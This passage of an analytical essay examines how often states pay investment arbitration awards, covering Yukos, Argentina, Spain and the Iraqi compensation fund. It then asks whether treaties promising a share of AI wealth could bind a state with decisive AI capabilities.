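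The United States also chose to pay rather than change course in a dispute over its cotton subsidies. Brazil won at the WTO and got permission to retaliate, including by suspending American patents and copyrights. From 2010 the United States paid Brazilian cotton farmers $147 million a year to keep the subsidies temporarily, and in 2014 it paid another $300 million to end the case. A winner that cannot retaliate effectively may wait much longer. Mexico won a NAFTA ruling in 2001 that the United States had to admit Mexican trucks, but the two countries settled only in 2011, two years after Mexico put tariffs on $2.4 billion of American goods.

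Counting the rulings that great powers obey and ignore would also make them look more law-abiding than they are, because they can often keep a case from being decided. In 1998 the United States stopped a NAFTA panel on Mexican sugar by not naming an arbitrator, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank critical of such treaties. Since 2019 it has kept the WTO's appeal body from working by blocking the appointment of judges. China's old investment treaties can also keep cases from being decided.

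Russia's payment over the *Arctic Sunrise* is the most useful comparison with the Yukos case. In September 2013, after activists tried to climb an oil platform in the Arctic, Russian forces boarded the Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship and arrested all thirty people on board. The Netherlands began an arbitration, and ITLOS, the tribunal that had freed Argentina's warship, ordered Russia to release the ship and crew in return for a €3.6 million bond. Russia took no part in either proceeding and did not obey the order. It freed the crew under a general amnesty that December and the ship the following summer.

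In 2017 the arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about €5.4 million plus interest. Russia rejected the award, but in May 2019 the Dutch and Russian governments announced that Russia had paid €2.7 million as a full and final settlement. The Netherlands passed the money to Greenpeace. Russia presented the payment as ending the two countries' complaints against each other and never accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction.

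Russia paid half of an award it had called invalid, while already refusing to pay the Yukos shareholders. The payment was less than a ten-thousandth of the Yukos damages. It went to another government that Russia still wanted to discuss other matters with, and did not require Russia to admit anything about how it had treated its largest oil company.

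## Why some states paid and others did not

States have usually paid at least part of an investment award when researchers can learn the outcome. A few states refuse to pay, and they owe most of the unpaid money. Creditors have seldom collected by selling a state's property. They had more success when refusing to pay kept the government from getting something it wanted, such as foreign loans, or when someone other than the state already controlled the money.

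### How often states pay

*State Compliance with Investment Awards* (2020), by Emmanuel Gaillard and Ilija Mitrev Penusliski, was the first large test of lawyers' long-held assumption that states nearly always pay. The researchers took 170 awards against the 32 states that investors had sued most often, and looked for evidence of payment in databases, official statements and the press. States had paid 85 of the awards. Annulment proceedings were pending on 34, and the researchers knew of no payment on the other 51.

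In *Compliance with ISDS Awards*, Chernykh, Langford and colleagues (2022) summarise these results and add 46 awards against 30 states that investors seldom sue. They found evidence of payment for ten awards and settlements for another five, but no information about payment for 24. They counted the other seven as non-compliance, although in four of those the state's challenge was still pending or had succeeded. States paid only three of the 46 awards without challenging them or facing enforcement proceedings by the investor.

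The most detailed public dataset comes from Strain, Lie and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance politics and international investment disputes*. Sixteen researchers traced 260 treaty cases that states had lost, using public information up to the end of 2022. In 236 of them the state had to pay compensation, and these had four outcomes:

- the state had paid all or part of the award in 101 cases (43%);
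- a court or committee had annulled the whole award in 17 (7%);
- the state had clearly refused to pay in 10 (4%);
- the researchers could not tell in 108 (46%), including 37 with legal proceedings that were pending or had only just ended.

The true refusal rate is surely above 4%, because the researchers counted a refusal only when they were nearly certain the state would never pay.

ICSID (2024) reports a much better record for its own awards. Losing parties had paid or settled 66% of the 151 damages awards made by the end of 2021 for which it had information, without a forced sale of property. ICSID also reports that creditors obtained satisfaction in 97% of cases with a known outcome. That figure excludes 40 awards, most of them still in enforcement proceedings. If those count as unpaid, the rate falls to about 72%.

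Only eight of the 151 creditors got their money through execution against the debtor's property. ICSID counts a payment as voluntary even if the state settled after enforcement proceedings had begun, so the threat of seizure may have helped in more cases.

ICSID's figures are higher partly because it asked creditors directly, whereas Strain and colleagues used only public sources. ICSID also excluded annulled awards and awards made outside its own system, including the Yukos awards. Strain and colleagues found that states paid non-ICSID awards less often.

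### What confidentiality hides

Nobody knows what share of awards states have paid in full. ICSID treated an award as satisfied if the creditor considered itself satisfied, however much it had received. Strain and colleagues count partial payment as payment. They list Gold Reserve's award as paid because Venezuela had paid the company more than $250 million, although it still owed $930 million.

Many settlements are confidential, and the known ones vary widely. Mongolia settled an $80 million award for $70 million. Pakistan settled an $845 million award without paying, by releasing the investor's ships and ending the other lawsuits between the two sides. Egypt owed Unión Fenosa Gas $2.01 billion after cutting off gas supplies to the company's export plant. They settled in 2021 by restarting the plant and reorganising its ownership, and Egypt made no direct payment.

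*Bargaining in the Shadow of Awards* (St John, Langford and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats an award as one step in a longer negotiation, which can also involve new contracts, changes in regulation and pressure through development banks. This describes Egypt's case well. A researcher who looks only for payment of the award will miss some disputes that ended to the investor's satisfaction.

Governments could easily fill some of these gaps. Mexico publishes its payments to foreign investors on a government website, while Canada does not make this information easy to find.

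### Who owes the unpaid money

Strain and colleagues found that by the end of 2022, Argentina had paid at least part of 83% of its awards, Venezuela 12% and Spain 5%. Spain's 5% is a single award, perhaps the one won by Masdar, an investor that gave up its damages to join a new Spanish incentive scheme. Spain made its first known cash payment only in 2025.

States were also less likely to pay larger awards. They left few awards below $100 million unpaid, but half of those above $1 billion.

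More recent counts come mostly from people who work for investors or finance their claims. *Compliance with and enforcement of investor-state arbitration awards* (2025), by Jeffery Commission and Hannah Howlett of the litigation funder Burford Capital, counts more than 100 unpaid awards involving 20 states. Nikos Lavranos, an arbitration specialist, ranks states by number of unpaid awards. In 2024 he put Spain first, followed by Venezuela, Russia, Mexico and Argentina, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Spain Tops the Ranking as the Most Non-compliant State*. Economía Digital's *España lidera el ranking mundial de laudos internacionales impagados* (2026) reports that Spain was first again in September 2026, with 25 unpaid awards.

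These rankings are a poor measure of refusal to pay because Lavranos counts an award as unpaid even while the state is still challenging it through legal procedures. Mexico ranked fourth even though Strain and colleagues found that it had paid more than 85% of its awards.

Russia owes by far the most in unpaid awards. Lavranos's *Report on Compliance with Investment Treaty Arbitration Awards 2023* (2023) put the amount at $60.1 billion, compared with $7.1 billion for Venezuela and $1.3 billion for Spain. City AM's *Governments owe $80bn in investor-state Arbitration losses* cites an estimate by the consultancy Thorndon Partners of more than $83 billion worldwide in 2024. The Yukos awards account for most of that total. A typical investor with a modest award therefore has a much better chance of payment than one might expect from the worldwide total.

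### The cases compared

The table shows what creditors are known to have collected by early December 2026. The years run from the award to the payment, or to the present if the debt is still outstanding. For NML, which held bonds, they run from Argentina's default.

| Creditor and debtor | Sum owed | Years | Property within reach | Collected | What brought payment or prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
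| Yukos shareholders, Russia | Over $66 billion | 12 | Little; reserves at Euroclear contested | Nothing known | Russia refuses; most of its property abroad is immune or belongs to state companies |
| Naftogaz, Russia | Over $5 billion | 3 | Buildings and a ship; the Finnish and Austrian part worth $180–500 million | Nothing known | Austrian immunity question undecided; Russia can contest the Norwegian freezes |
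| Sedelmayer, Russia | $2.35 million plus interest | About 16 | Buildings in Germany and Sweden | A large part, perhaps all | Forced auctions |
| The Netherlands (*Arctic Sunrise*), Russia | €5.4 million plus interest | 2 | None pursued | €2.7 million | Agreement between the governments |
| Crystallex, Venezuela | $1.4 billion in 2017, about $1 billion now | 10 | Shares in Citgo's parent | Several hundred million dollars | Threat to Citgo; the sale needs a US licence |
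| Five award holders, Argentina | About $677 million | 5 to 8 | None seized | About 75%, in bonds | Argentina wanted to borrow abroad |
| NML, Argentina | About $3 billion | 14 | Very little | $2.28 billion | Injunction against paying other bondholders |
| Renewable energy investors, Spain | €2.37 billion | Up to 8 | Some property outside the EU | €32 million | EU law and Spain's own resistance |
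| Song, China | Over $60 million | Nearly 2 | None identified | Nothing known | Challenge in Switzerland, pending at last report |

Ability to pay does not explain which states paid. Spain could easily settle its whole debt but has not, while Argentina paid when it was short of dollars.

The legal quality of the claim explains little more about which states paid. Many of Spain's creditors hold ICSID awards and have collected almost nothing, while NML collected about three-quarters of its claim with ordinary court judgments.

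Sedelmayer is the only creditor in the table who collected mainly through forced sales, and his original award was about a two-thousandth of what Russia owes Naftogaz.

Crystallex and NML received payments before any major asset was sold, because each threatened something its debtor wanted to keep. Crystallex depends on the US government for the rest of its money, much as Spain's creditors inside the EU depend on the European Commission.

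Nine prominent disputes are useful mainly for testing explanations that economists developed for government loans. They cannot prove what causes states to pay, particularly since quick, quiet payments rarely become well known.

### Reputation and future borrowing

Lenders, like award holders, can seldom seize a government's property. *Debt with Potential Repudiation* (1981), by Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz, explains why governments repay anyway. In its model, a state's income rises and falls, so the state values being able to borrow in bad years. If it defaults, lenders never lend to it again. The state repays as long as losing future loans would hurt it more than making the payment, and lenders refuse to lend it more than it would choose to repay.

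Argentina settled with both the treaty investors and NML when it wanted to borrow abroad again. The legal scholar Daniel Peat studied the treaty awards in detail. According to Chernykh and colleagues, he concluded that the system for enforcing awards had little influence on Argentina, but that access to bond markets and development bank loans, trade preferences, and opinion in Congress and among the public mattered.

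Spain still borrows normally despite its unpaid awards. Russia sold €2 billion of bonds to international investors in November 2020, nine months after a Dutch court restored the Yukos awards against it. Lenders mainly care whether a government will repay them, and both states had good records of doing so. A state's concern for its credit helps an award holder only if refusing to pay the award makes borrowing harder.

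### Why reputation may not be enough

Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1989) that fear of losing future loans is not enough to make states repay even ordinary debt, because a state can save for bad years instead of borrowing in them.

Suppose lenders never let a state owe more than $100, and both loans and savings carry 5% interest. When the debt reaches $100, the state defaults. After that, whenever it would have reduced its debt, it saves the same sum abroad. If it would have cut the debt to $80, it now has $20 saved, and in a bad year it withdraws that $20 instead of borrowing.

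Let *y* be its income this year, *D* the debt it would have had last year and *D′* the debt it would have this year. Its spending in each case is:

- if it repays: *y* − 1.05*D* + *D′*
- if it defaults and saves: *y* + 1.05(100 − *D*) − (100 − *D′*) = *y* − 1.05*D* + *D′* + 5

The state can therefore spend $5 more every year than it would have spent as a borrower. Lenders would foresee this and never lend. Since they do lend, Bulow and Rogoff concluded that states must have some reason to repay other than protecting their reputation for repayment, such as creditors' legal power to interfere with their trade.

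The argument holds only if the state can keep savings where creditors cannot seize them, and immunity protects central bank reserves in this way. Russia had built up more than $600 billion of reserves by early 2022 and its government had little foreign debt, so it resembled the saver in the model more than the borrower. The EU's later freeze of Russian reserves showed that governments can make such savings unusable even when private creditors cannot.

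Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe replied in 1998 that a default can also damage trust in a government's other dealings, a loss that savings do not replace. This may explain why Russia paid half of the *Arctic Sunrise* award, which it owed to a government it still had to deal with, but paid nothing to the Yukos shareholders. It also suggests that governments are better placed than companies to collect from a powerful state, though a government may accept less in exchange for cooperation on other matters.

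### Direct sanctions

Bulow and Rogoff developed the alternative in another paper that year, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*. Creditors can make trade and payments more costly for a state that defaults, and the state will pay up to that cost to avoid it. Both sides gain from a deal, so they bargain over how much the state pays, and creditors commonly settle for less than the full debt.

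NML's injunction blocked Argentina's payments to its other bondholders, which made refusal far more expensive than the debt. Even then, the funds gave a discount. The American suspension of Argentina's trade preferences cost the country too little to have the same effect.

The model also helps to explain Venezuela's change of behaviour. When it paid part of its debt to Crystallex in 2018, it could hope to keep Citgo by paying one creditor. By 2025 the claims on the shares exceeded even Venezuela's own valuation of Citgo. Paying any single creditor would no longer have let Venezuela keep the company, so each creditor had less power to make it pay. Additional creditors claiming the same asset can therefore reduce the pressure on a state to pay any of them.

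An investor can rarely apply such pressure alone. NML needed a New York court with power over the banks in the payment chain, and a trade sanction requires a government willing to act for its investors. Western governments have already imposed severe sanctions on Russia over Ukraine. These give Russia no reason to pay the Yukos awards, because paying would not lead those governments to lift them.

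### Domestic interests

A state is more likely to pay if influential people at home gain from the payment. Fernando Broner, Alberto Martin and Jaume Ventura argued in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets* (2010) that this can protect even foreign-held debt, because foreigners can respond to a likely default by selling their bonds to the debtor's own citizens, whom the government does not want to harm. Treaty awards have much less domestic support, because treaties protect foreign investors and foreign funds are the usual buyers of awards.

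Some people in a state can benefit when it pays. Macri's government in Argentina, for example, paid the holdout bondholders to get foreign capital. According to City AM, Thorndon Partners found that states sometimes delay payment until after an election.

In Russia, nearly every domestic interest weighs against paying. State companies hold most of what Yukos owned, and the money would go to former associates of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, whom Putin imprisoned. No leader likely to settle, as Macri did in Argentina, is in sight. In Spain, a minister who paid would face legal risk under EU law and would also have to defend the cost to voters.

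Publicity might influence whether a state pays. Global Legal Post's *Investors using media to pressurise states into paying $83bn* reports Thorndon's view that public pressure and aggressive enforcement may have led Spain to pay Blasket ahead of other award holders in 2025. Thorndon advises litigants on publicity, so it has an interest in this explanation. The award's Japanese origin may explain the payment better, as Blasket has also publicised its other awards against Spain but has not been paid on them.

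Direct costs and domestic politics explain the nine cases better than reputation does. But an award holder controls neither, and a change of government can take decades. Two much larger compensation programmes avoided this problem because the money was already outside the debtor's control.

### Iran's security account

In November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. American companies that had lost property and contracts in the revolution were suing Iran and attaching its assets in American courts. Under the Algiers Accords of January 1981, which Algeria mediated, Iran freed the hostages, and the United States released most of the money and ended the lawsuits. The companies had to take their claims to a new tribunal in The Hague instead.

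Iran recovered only part of its money immediately. Some of the rest was used to repay American banks, and $1 billion went into a security account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank. Algeria's central bank acted as escrow agent, a neutral party that holds money and releases it under agreed rules. When an American claimant won, the tribunal's president notified the Algerian bank, which instructed the Dutch bank to pay. The claimant did not need to find Iranian property, prove that it was used commercially or ask Iran for anything.

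Iran also promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. It did so for about a decade, but from late 1992 it let the balance stay below the minimum. In 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran was violating its obligation. By then, money from the account had paid most of the private American claims.

The United States could obtain this arrangement because it held assets that Iran badly wanted back during its war with Iraq. Iran agreed to give up control of a small part of them to recover much of the rest. Money already in the account was safe, but Iran could still break its promise to add more, as the later shortfall showed.

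### Iraq's oil revenue

The Iraqi programme solved that problem by taking money from new revenue. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council declared Iraq liable for the losses from its invasion. The Council created the UN Compensation Commission to decide claims and a fund to pay them, and later capped Iraq's contribution to the fund at 30% of its oil export revenue.

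The United Nations Compensation Commission received about 2.7 million claims from individuals, companies and governments, for a total of $352.5 billion. It awarded $52.4 billion, about 15% of that, to 1.5 million claimants. The Security Council had already settled that Iraq was liable, so the commission did not have to decide this case by case. Its panels mainly checked losses, and they handled many of the small claims in bulk with fixed sums.

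At first the compensation fund had little money. Sanctions had cut off nearly all of Iraq's legal oil exports, and for five years its government refused to sell oil on the UN's terms, despite severe shortages of food and medicine. Iraq accepted the oil-for-food programme in 1996. Buyers then paid for the oil into an account that the UN controlled, and 30% went to compensation before Iraq could use any of the rest on approved purchases. Even though the UN controlled the proceeds, Iraq could still decide whether to sell any oil.

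The Security Council reduced the share to 25% in 2000 and to 5% in 2003, after the American-led invasion had removed Saddam Hussein. Later Iraqi governments kept contributing, with a pause from 2014 while the country was fighting Islamic State. They had regained control of the oil revenue by then, but they wanted to end the last obligations the Council had imposed over Kuwait. The fund made its final payment in January 2022, more than thirty years after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

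Iraq had lost a war and depended on a single export, oil, which foreign navies could stop. The UN Security Council resolutions that took part of its oil revenue bound every UN member, so an oil company that paid Baghdad directly risked punishment at home. The resolutions passed because none of the Council's five permanent members vetoed them. Russia, the United States and China are permanent members and could veto any similar claim on their own revenue.

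## Whether a treaty claim could bind a state with decisive AI capabilities

No treaty yet gives other countries or their citizens a share of AI wealth. If one did, a government that broke it could probably keep most claimants out of investment arbitration, because a promised payment is not usually an investment and some American treaties let the state decide what its security requires. Foreign shareholders in an AI company would have a better legal claim. But either group would collect only if the state still needed something from other countries. A state has decisive AI capabilities if its AI is so far ahead of everyone else's that other states can put little economic or military pressure on it, and such a state would need very little from them.

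### Proposals for sharing AI wealth

A benefit-sharing commitment is a promise by a state or company to pay others a share of the wealth that AI produces. The best-known early proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2019) by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, was for AI companies to commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits too large to earn without a fundamental breakthrough. OpenAI had a similar arrangement, which capped its investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to a nonprofit. It dropped the cap in 2025, before any investor is known to have reached it.

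Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) review ways to share money from AI internationally in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. Governments could tax AI profits and raise foreign aid, or pay into a global fund with AI companies. A public body could also buy shares in these companies and distribute the dividends abroad. The researchers warn that countries would doubt such promises because international commitments often lack strong enforcement.

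The sums under official discussion are much smaller. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing power, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). The same month, *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from the T7 think tanks that advise the G7 governments, recommended binding rights of access to AI because a few providers can currently withdraw that access.

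American politicians and companies have talked more about paying Americans than about paying foreigners. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to American public funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Foreigners hoping for a share would have to compete with these domestic claims.

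In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that leading AI companies sell shares worldwide, with perhaps a 20% limit for any one country. The host government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

### Is a promised share an investment?

The ICSID Convention covers investment disputes but does not define "investment". Many tribunals use four criteria from *Salini v. Morocco*, a 2001 case about Italian companies that built a Moroccan motorway. Under these criteria, an investment should involve a contribution of money or other assets, last for some time, carry risk and help the host state's economy develop. Waibel finds in *Subject Matter Jurisdiction* that tribunals have moved towards an objective definition of this kind, although the *Salini* criteria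 have many critics.

A country owed 1% of AI profits under a benefit-sharing treaty would fail at least two of the criteria, because it has contributed nothing to the business and has no money at risk. It also could not bring its claim to ICSID, which hears claims by private investors against states, not claims by one government against another. Citizens entitled to an annual payment would have the same difficulty meeting the criteria. A benefit-sharing treaty would therefore need its own tribunal or a clause sending disputes to an existing court.

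Governments could instead sell bonds whose payments rise with AI profits. Buyers would at least have paid for something, but tribunals have disagreed about whether government bonds count as investments:

- In *Abaclat v. Argentina*, the tribunal accepted a claim by Italian holders of defaulted Argentine bonds. The treaty between Italy and Argentina expressly listed "obligations, private or public titles" among the assets it protected.
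- In *Poštová banka v. Greece*, a Slovak bank complained that Greece had changed the terms of its bonds by legislation in 2012. The tribunal declined jurisdiction in April 2015. The treaty between Slovakia and Greece mentioned company shares and debentures but not government debt, and an annulment committee let the decision stand the following year.

The bank argued that its bonds were a claim to money and a right to performance under a contract, according to UNCTAD's *Poštová banka and Istrokapital v. Greece*. The tribunal replied that if any asset qualified as an investment, the treaty's examples would serve no purpose, as Opinio Juris' *Guest Post* (2015) explains. It also held that government debt is not equivalent to private debt, IISD notes.

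The difference between these treaties suggests that drafting could solve much of the problem. A treaty that named AI-linked bonds as a protected asset would give their holders a good argument, though a tribunal that applied *Salini* strictly might still reject it. Shares in an AI company need no special drafting because investment treaties routinely list shares, and a shareholder contributes money and risks losing it. A claim under Bostrom's proposal would therefore reach a tribunal more easily than a claim under a fund that only receives payments.

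### Which claimants have a treaty

Even a shareholder can bring a claim only if its home country has a treaty with the United States that allows investor arbitration. The United States has bilateral investment treaties with about forty countries, most of them developing or formerly communist, and trade agreements with investor arbitration with several others, including South Korea and Singapore. It has no treaty that gives investors from China, India, Japan, Germany, France or the United Kingdom a general right to arbitrate. Some of these governments can sue the United States at the International Court of Justice under old friendship treaties, but their investors cannot bring claims there themselves.

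China has over a hundred investment treaties, but many of the older ones allow arbitration only over the amount of compensation. Foreign investors often own shares in an offshore company that controls a Chinese business through contracts, so they would first have to show that a treaty protects this indirect interest. China and the United States have no investment treaty with each other.

An investor from a country without a treaty could hold its shares through a company in a country that has one, as the Russians behind Yukos did, but it would have to do this before the dispute arose. American treaties also usually let the host government deny protection to a foreign-owned shell company with no real business in the country where it is registered.

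### Security exceptions

The US-South Korea trade agreement shows how a government could end a claim about AI without having to persuade the tribunal. Under Article 23.2, in the US government's copy of *Exceptions* (2023), nothing in the agreement prevents a country from applying measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. A footnote adds that if a country invokes the article in an arbitration, "the tribunal or panel hearing the matter shall find that the exception applies".

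This leaves the arbitrators almost nothing to decide. Unlike the Devas tribunal, they could not split a measure into a security part and a part that requires compensation.

A shareholder could still argue that a government may need to take over an AI company for its security but does not need to underpay the owners. A tribunal might be inclined to accept this sensible distinction if the security claim was plainly made in bad faith. But under the treaty's text, the state decides which measures are necessary, and those measures include withholding money.

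Other treaties leave more to the arbitrators. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* contrasts the Korean agreement with the one between the European Union and Japan. Under the EU-Japan agreement, a state decides whether its action is necessary, but a tribunal can decide whether a real security interest is at stake. A tribunal would probably find such an interest in advanced AI, since it has obvious military uses.

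The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade treaty, limits its security exception to a list of situations such as war and trade in arms. Sekine (2023) explains that American trade agreements omit this list and so give the state more discretion. The list legally constrains governments. In December 2022, trade panels rejected American security defences of tariffs on steel and aluminium and of labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. The United States replied that panels could not judge its security, and kept the measures in place.

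A state could also take AI profits through a special tax. The Korean agreement excludes most tax measures, but it allows a claim that a tax amounts to expropriation. The investor must first submit the question to a senior tax official from each country. If both officials agree within 180 days that the tax is not an expropriation, the claim ends. Otherwise, the investor can go to arbitration. This protects a Korean investor reasonably well, because the officials can block the claim only if the Korean one agrees.

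If the investor won, the tribunal could award only money. It could not order the government to return the company or withdraw the measure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the U.S.-South Korea Free Trade Agreement (KORUS FTA)*.

### Leaving the treaty

A state can usually leave an investment treaty by giving notice. Many treaties have a sunset clause, which protects existing investments for a fixed period after the state leaves. That period is twenty years under the Energy Charter Treaty and normally ten under American bilateral treaties.

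The US–Korea agreement has no such clause and ends 180 days after either country gives notice. A government planning to take over an AI company could leave the agreement first and wait six months. The company's foreign shareholders could then have no tribunal able to hear their claims, as happened to TransCanada after NAFTA ended.

Two governments can also agree to cancel a sunset clause. In 2020, 23 EU countries signed an agreement that ended investment treaties among themselves and cancelled the treaties' sunset clauses.

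A benefit-sharing treaty raises a different problem, because most of the benefits it promises are due in the future. Under the general law of treaties, ending a treaty does not erase rights the parties have already acquired. The recipients could presumably still claim any payment that was overdue when the state left, but not payments for later years unless the treaty provided for them. Drafters could rule out withdrawal for fifty years, but the US Congress could still later pass a law overriding the treaty in American courts, even if the country remained in breach of it internationally.

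The state might also argue that AI had changed the world so much that the treaty no longer applied. International law accepts a fundamental change of circumstances as a reason for ending a treaty, but only in rare cases and only if the parties did not foresee the change. This argument should fail against a benefit-sharing treaty, because the treaty's purpose would be to prepare for such a change.

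### A takeover in numbers

Suppose a government takes over its country's leading AI company, pays the shareholders half of what their shares are worth and stops the payments it had promised to other countries. Such a takeover is no longer far-fetched. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for one in October 2026, while *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argued against government ownership. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains that the US Constitution lets the government take a company's shares if it pays "just compensation", and warns that the government might get them for much less than the market price.

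The company in this example is worth $1.4 trillion, which Porcaro gives as the target valuation for Anthropic's flotation in November 2026. All the other numbers are invented. Investors from countries with a treaty own 10% of the company, so being paid half price costs them $70 billion. The state had also promised $10 billion a year of AI profits to an international fund. At 5% interest, twenty years of those payments are worth about $125 billion today:

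10 × (1 − 1.05^−20) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 125

Assume that both claims survive every objection described above. The state then saves $195 billion by refusing to pay. Its creditors find and sell $5 billion of its commercial property abroad. Other costs continue every year:

- Lenders charge 0.05 percentage points more on $30 trillion of government debt, which costs $15 billion.
- Trading partners retaliate, which costs the economy $30 billion.
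- Foreign suppliers of chips and chip-making machines raise prices or delay deliveries, which costs $10 billion.

In the same calculation for a state whose AI has become decisive, the state finances itself at home, makes its own chips and loses only $2 billion a year from reduced trade. Its AI profits have grown tenfold, and so have the payments due to the fund, which was promised a percentage of those profits.

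| Value today over twenty years, billions of dollars | State that depends on others | State with decisive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation withheld | 70 | 70 |
| Payments to the fund withheld | 125 | 1,246 |
| **Saved by refusing** | **195** | **1,316** |
| Property seized abroad | 5 | 5 |
| More expensive borrowing | 187 | 0 |
| Lost trade | 374 | 25 |
| More expensive chips | 125 | 0 |
| **Cost of refusing** | **691** | **30** |
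| **Net result of refusing** | **−496** | **+1,286** |

The first state should pay, because penalties of about $15 billion a year, only 0.05% of a $30 trillion economy, would be enough to make refusal a mistake. But it does better by refusing if it thinks there is less than a 28% chance that lenders, trading partners and suppliers will all impose these penalties, and that otherwise none of them will. Spain still borrows normally, and the American trade sanction against Argentina was mild, so a government might well think the chance is below 28%.

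The second state gains a great deal by refusing. Growth in the payments is enough to make refusal profitable, even if the state remains just as dependent on other countries. If AI profits grew tenfold while the state still needed foreign lenders, customers and chips, it would save $1,316 billion by refusing and lose $691 billion. A promise to share a percentage of AI profits is therefore most tempting to break if AI succeeds, unless the penalties grow too. Capping the payments would make the promise easier to keep, but would leave other countries with a very small part of the wealth they had hoped to share.

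Unlike the fund, the foreign shareholders may be able to seek compensation without relying on a treaty. In 1931 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitled a Russian company to just compensation for shipbuilding contracts that the American government had requisitioned in 1917. Foreign owners of an American AI company could make the same claim, alongside American shareholders demanding the same price. The fund would have much more trouble suing in the United States, because the federal court that hears most large money claims against the government generally cannot hear claims that depend on a treaty.

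### Why dependence might keep the state bound

One argument that a treaty claim could bind such a state is that no country can build advanced AI alone, and this may stay true for a long time. The most advanced chips depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. AI companies also need vast amounts of capital and sell their products around the world, and Anthropic's decision to go public suggests that even the leading companies want more money than private investors can easily provide. A government that cheated foreign shareholders would make chips, capital and foreign customers harder to get.

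Bostrom adds that wide ownership gives foreign shareholders domestic allies. If politicians, pension funds and wealthy citizens own the same shares, many powerful people lose from an expropriation. Shared ownership can protect foreign-held government debt in the same way. This seems to be the most promising feature of his proposal, but it gives little help to a country that was promised money and owns no shares.

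A deal can also be self-enforcing if each side keeps giving the other something. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal in which a lagging country agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leading country shares other discoveries in return. Either can punish the other by ending the deal. But if being ahead is very valuable, the deal prevents a race only when the gap between the two countries falls within a certain range. If the gap is too wide, the lagging country presumably has little to threaten the leading one with.

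As of late 2026, the evidence mostly suggests that states still depend on one another. Dennis and colleagues identified two countries at the frontier of AI, the United States and China, and neither can yet ignore the rest of the world. A state that pulled ahead might not be sure of keeping its lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that rivals may expect an American advantage to be temporary. The leader might expect this too, which would give it a reason to keep its word to partners it may need again.

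A weakness of this argument is that the countries with leverage are mostly not the ones benefit-sharing is supposed to help. *Position* (2026) notes that advanced chips and leading AI companies are concentrated in a few rich countries. The Netherlands could demand a share of AI wealth and cause real trouble if it did not get one. Most poorer countries supply little that an AI company could not get elsewhere. The Dutch might help them, but would more likely use their leverage for their own benefit. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* describes how, under similar agreements, developing countries gave researchers access to genetic resources and usually did not receive the benefits they expected.

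### Why a shift in power might void the bargain

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a deal to a conflict but still fail to make one, because one of them will later have the power and a reason to break it. James Fearon set out the idea in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), and Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power are the shared cause of several kinds of conflict.

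Powell's reasoning gives a limit on what a state can credibly promise. Suppose two states divide a fixed amount of wealth each year. The leader could use force to take everything, with a probability *p* of success, but fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of the wealth. On average it could secure *p*(1 − *d*) for itself. It will never accept less than that, so the most it can credibly promise the other state is:

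1 − *p*(1 − *d*)

If the leader has an even chance of winning and fighting would destroy 20% of the wealth, it can credibly promise others up to 60% of the wealth. If AI makes victory certain, the limit falls to 20%. If AI also makes coercion so precise that it destroys only 2%, the limit falls to 2%, and a treaty that promised 20% would no longer be credible.

In Powell's model, a state that expects to lose enough power attacks while it still can, even though both sides would be better off with a deal they could trust. Patient states fight if the probability of winning shifts by more than *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the disputed benefits that fighting destroys. If *d* is 20%, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to the period before one country develops superintelligence, AI that far surpasses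 humans.

Powell was writing about war, and his model probably makes a benefit-sharing promise look stronger than it is. A state that already controls the AI and its profits can keep them by ceasing to pay, without having to win a war. The other countries must then decide whether to respond.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. The two states could therefore agree to share before they knew who would win, but the winner would no longer have an incentive to honour the deal. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that no realistic commitment can change states' incentives once they believe their survival is at stake. That argument applies better to a race for military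 superiority than to profit-sharing, since paying a few percent of AI profits would not threaten anyone's survival.

Patell and Guest describe a further difficulty, the type shift problem. A government may sincerely intend to keep a promise, but its leaders can be replaced, or power can change them. Macri's election helped Argentina's creditors, but a change of government could just as easily hurt them.

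One reasonable objection to this pessimism is that a state made enormously rich by AI might not miss 1% of its wealth, so it might give voluntarily what it could not be forced to pay. This is possible, but rich countries could already afford to give more than they do. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

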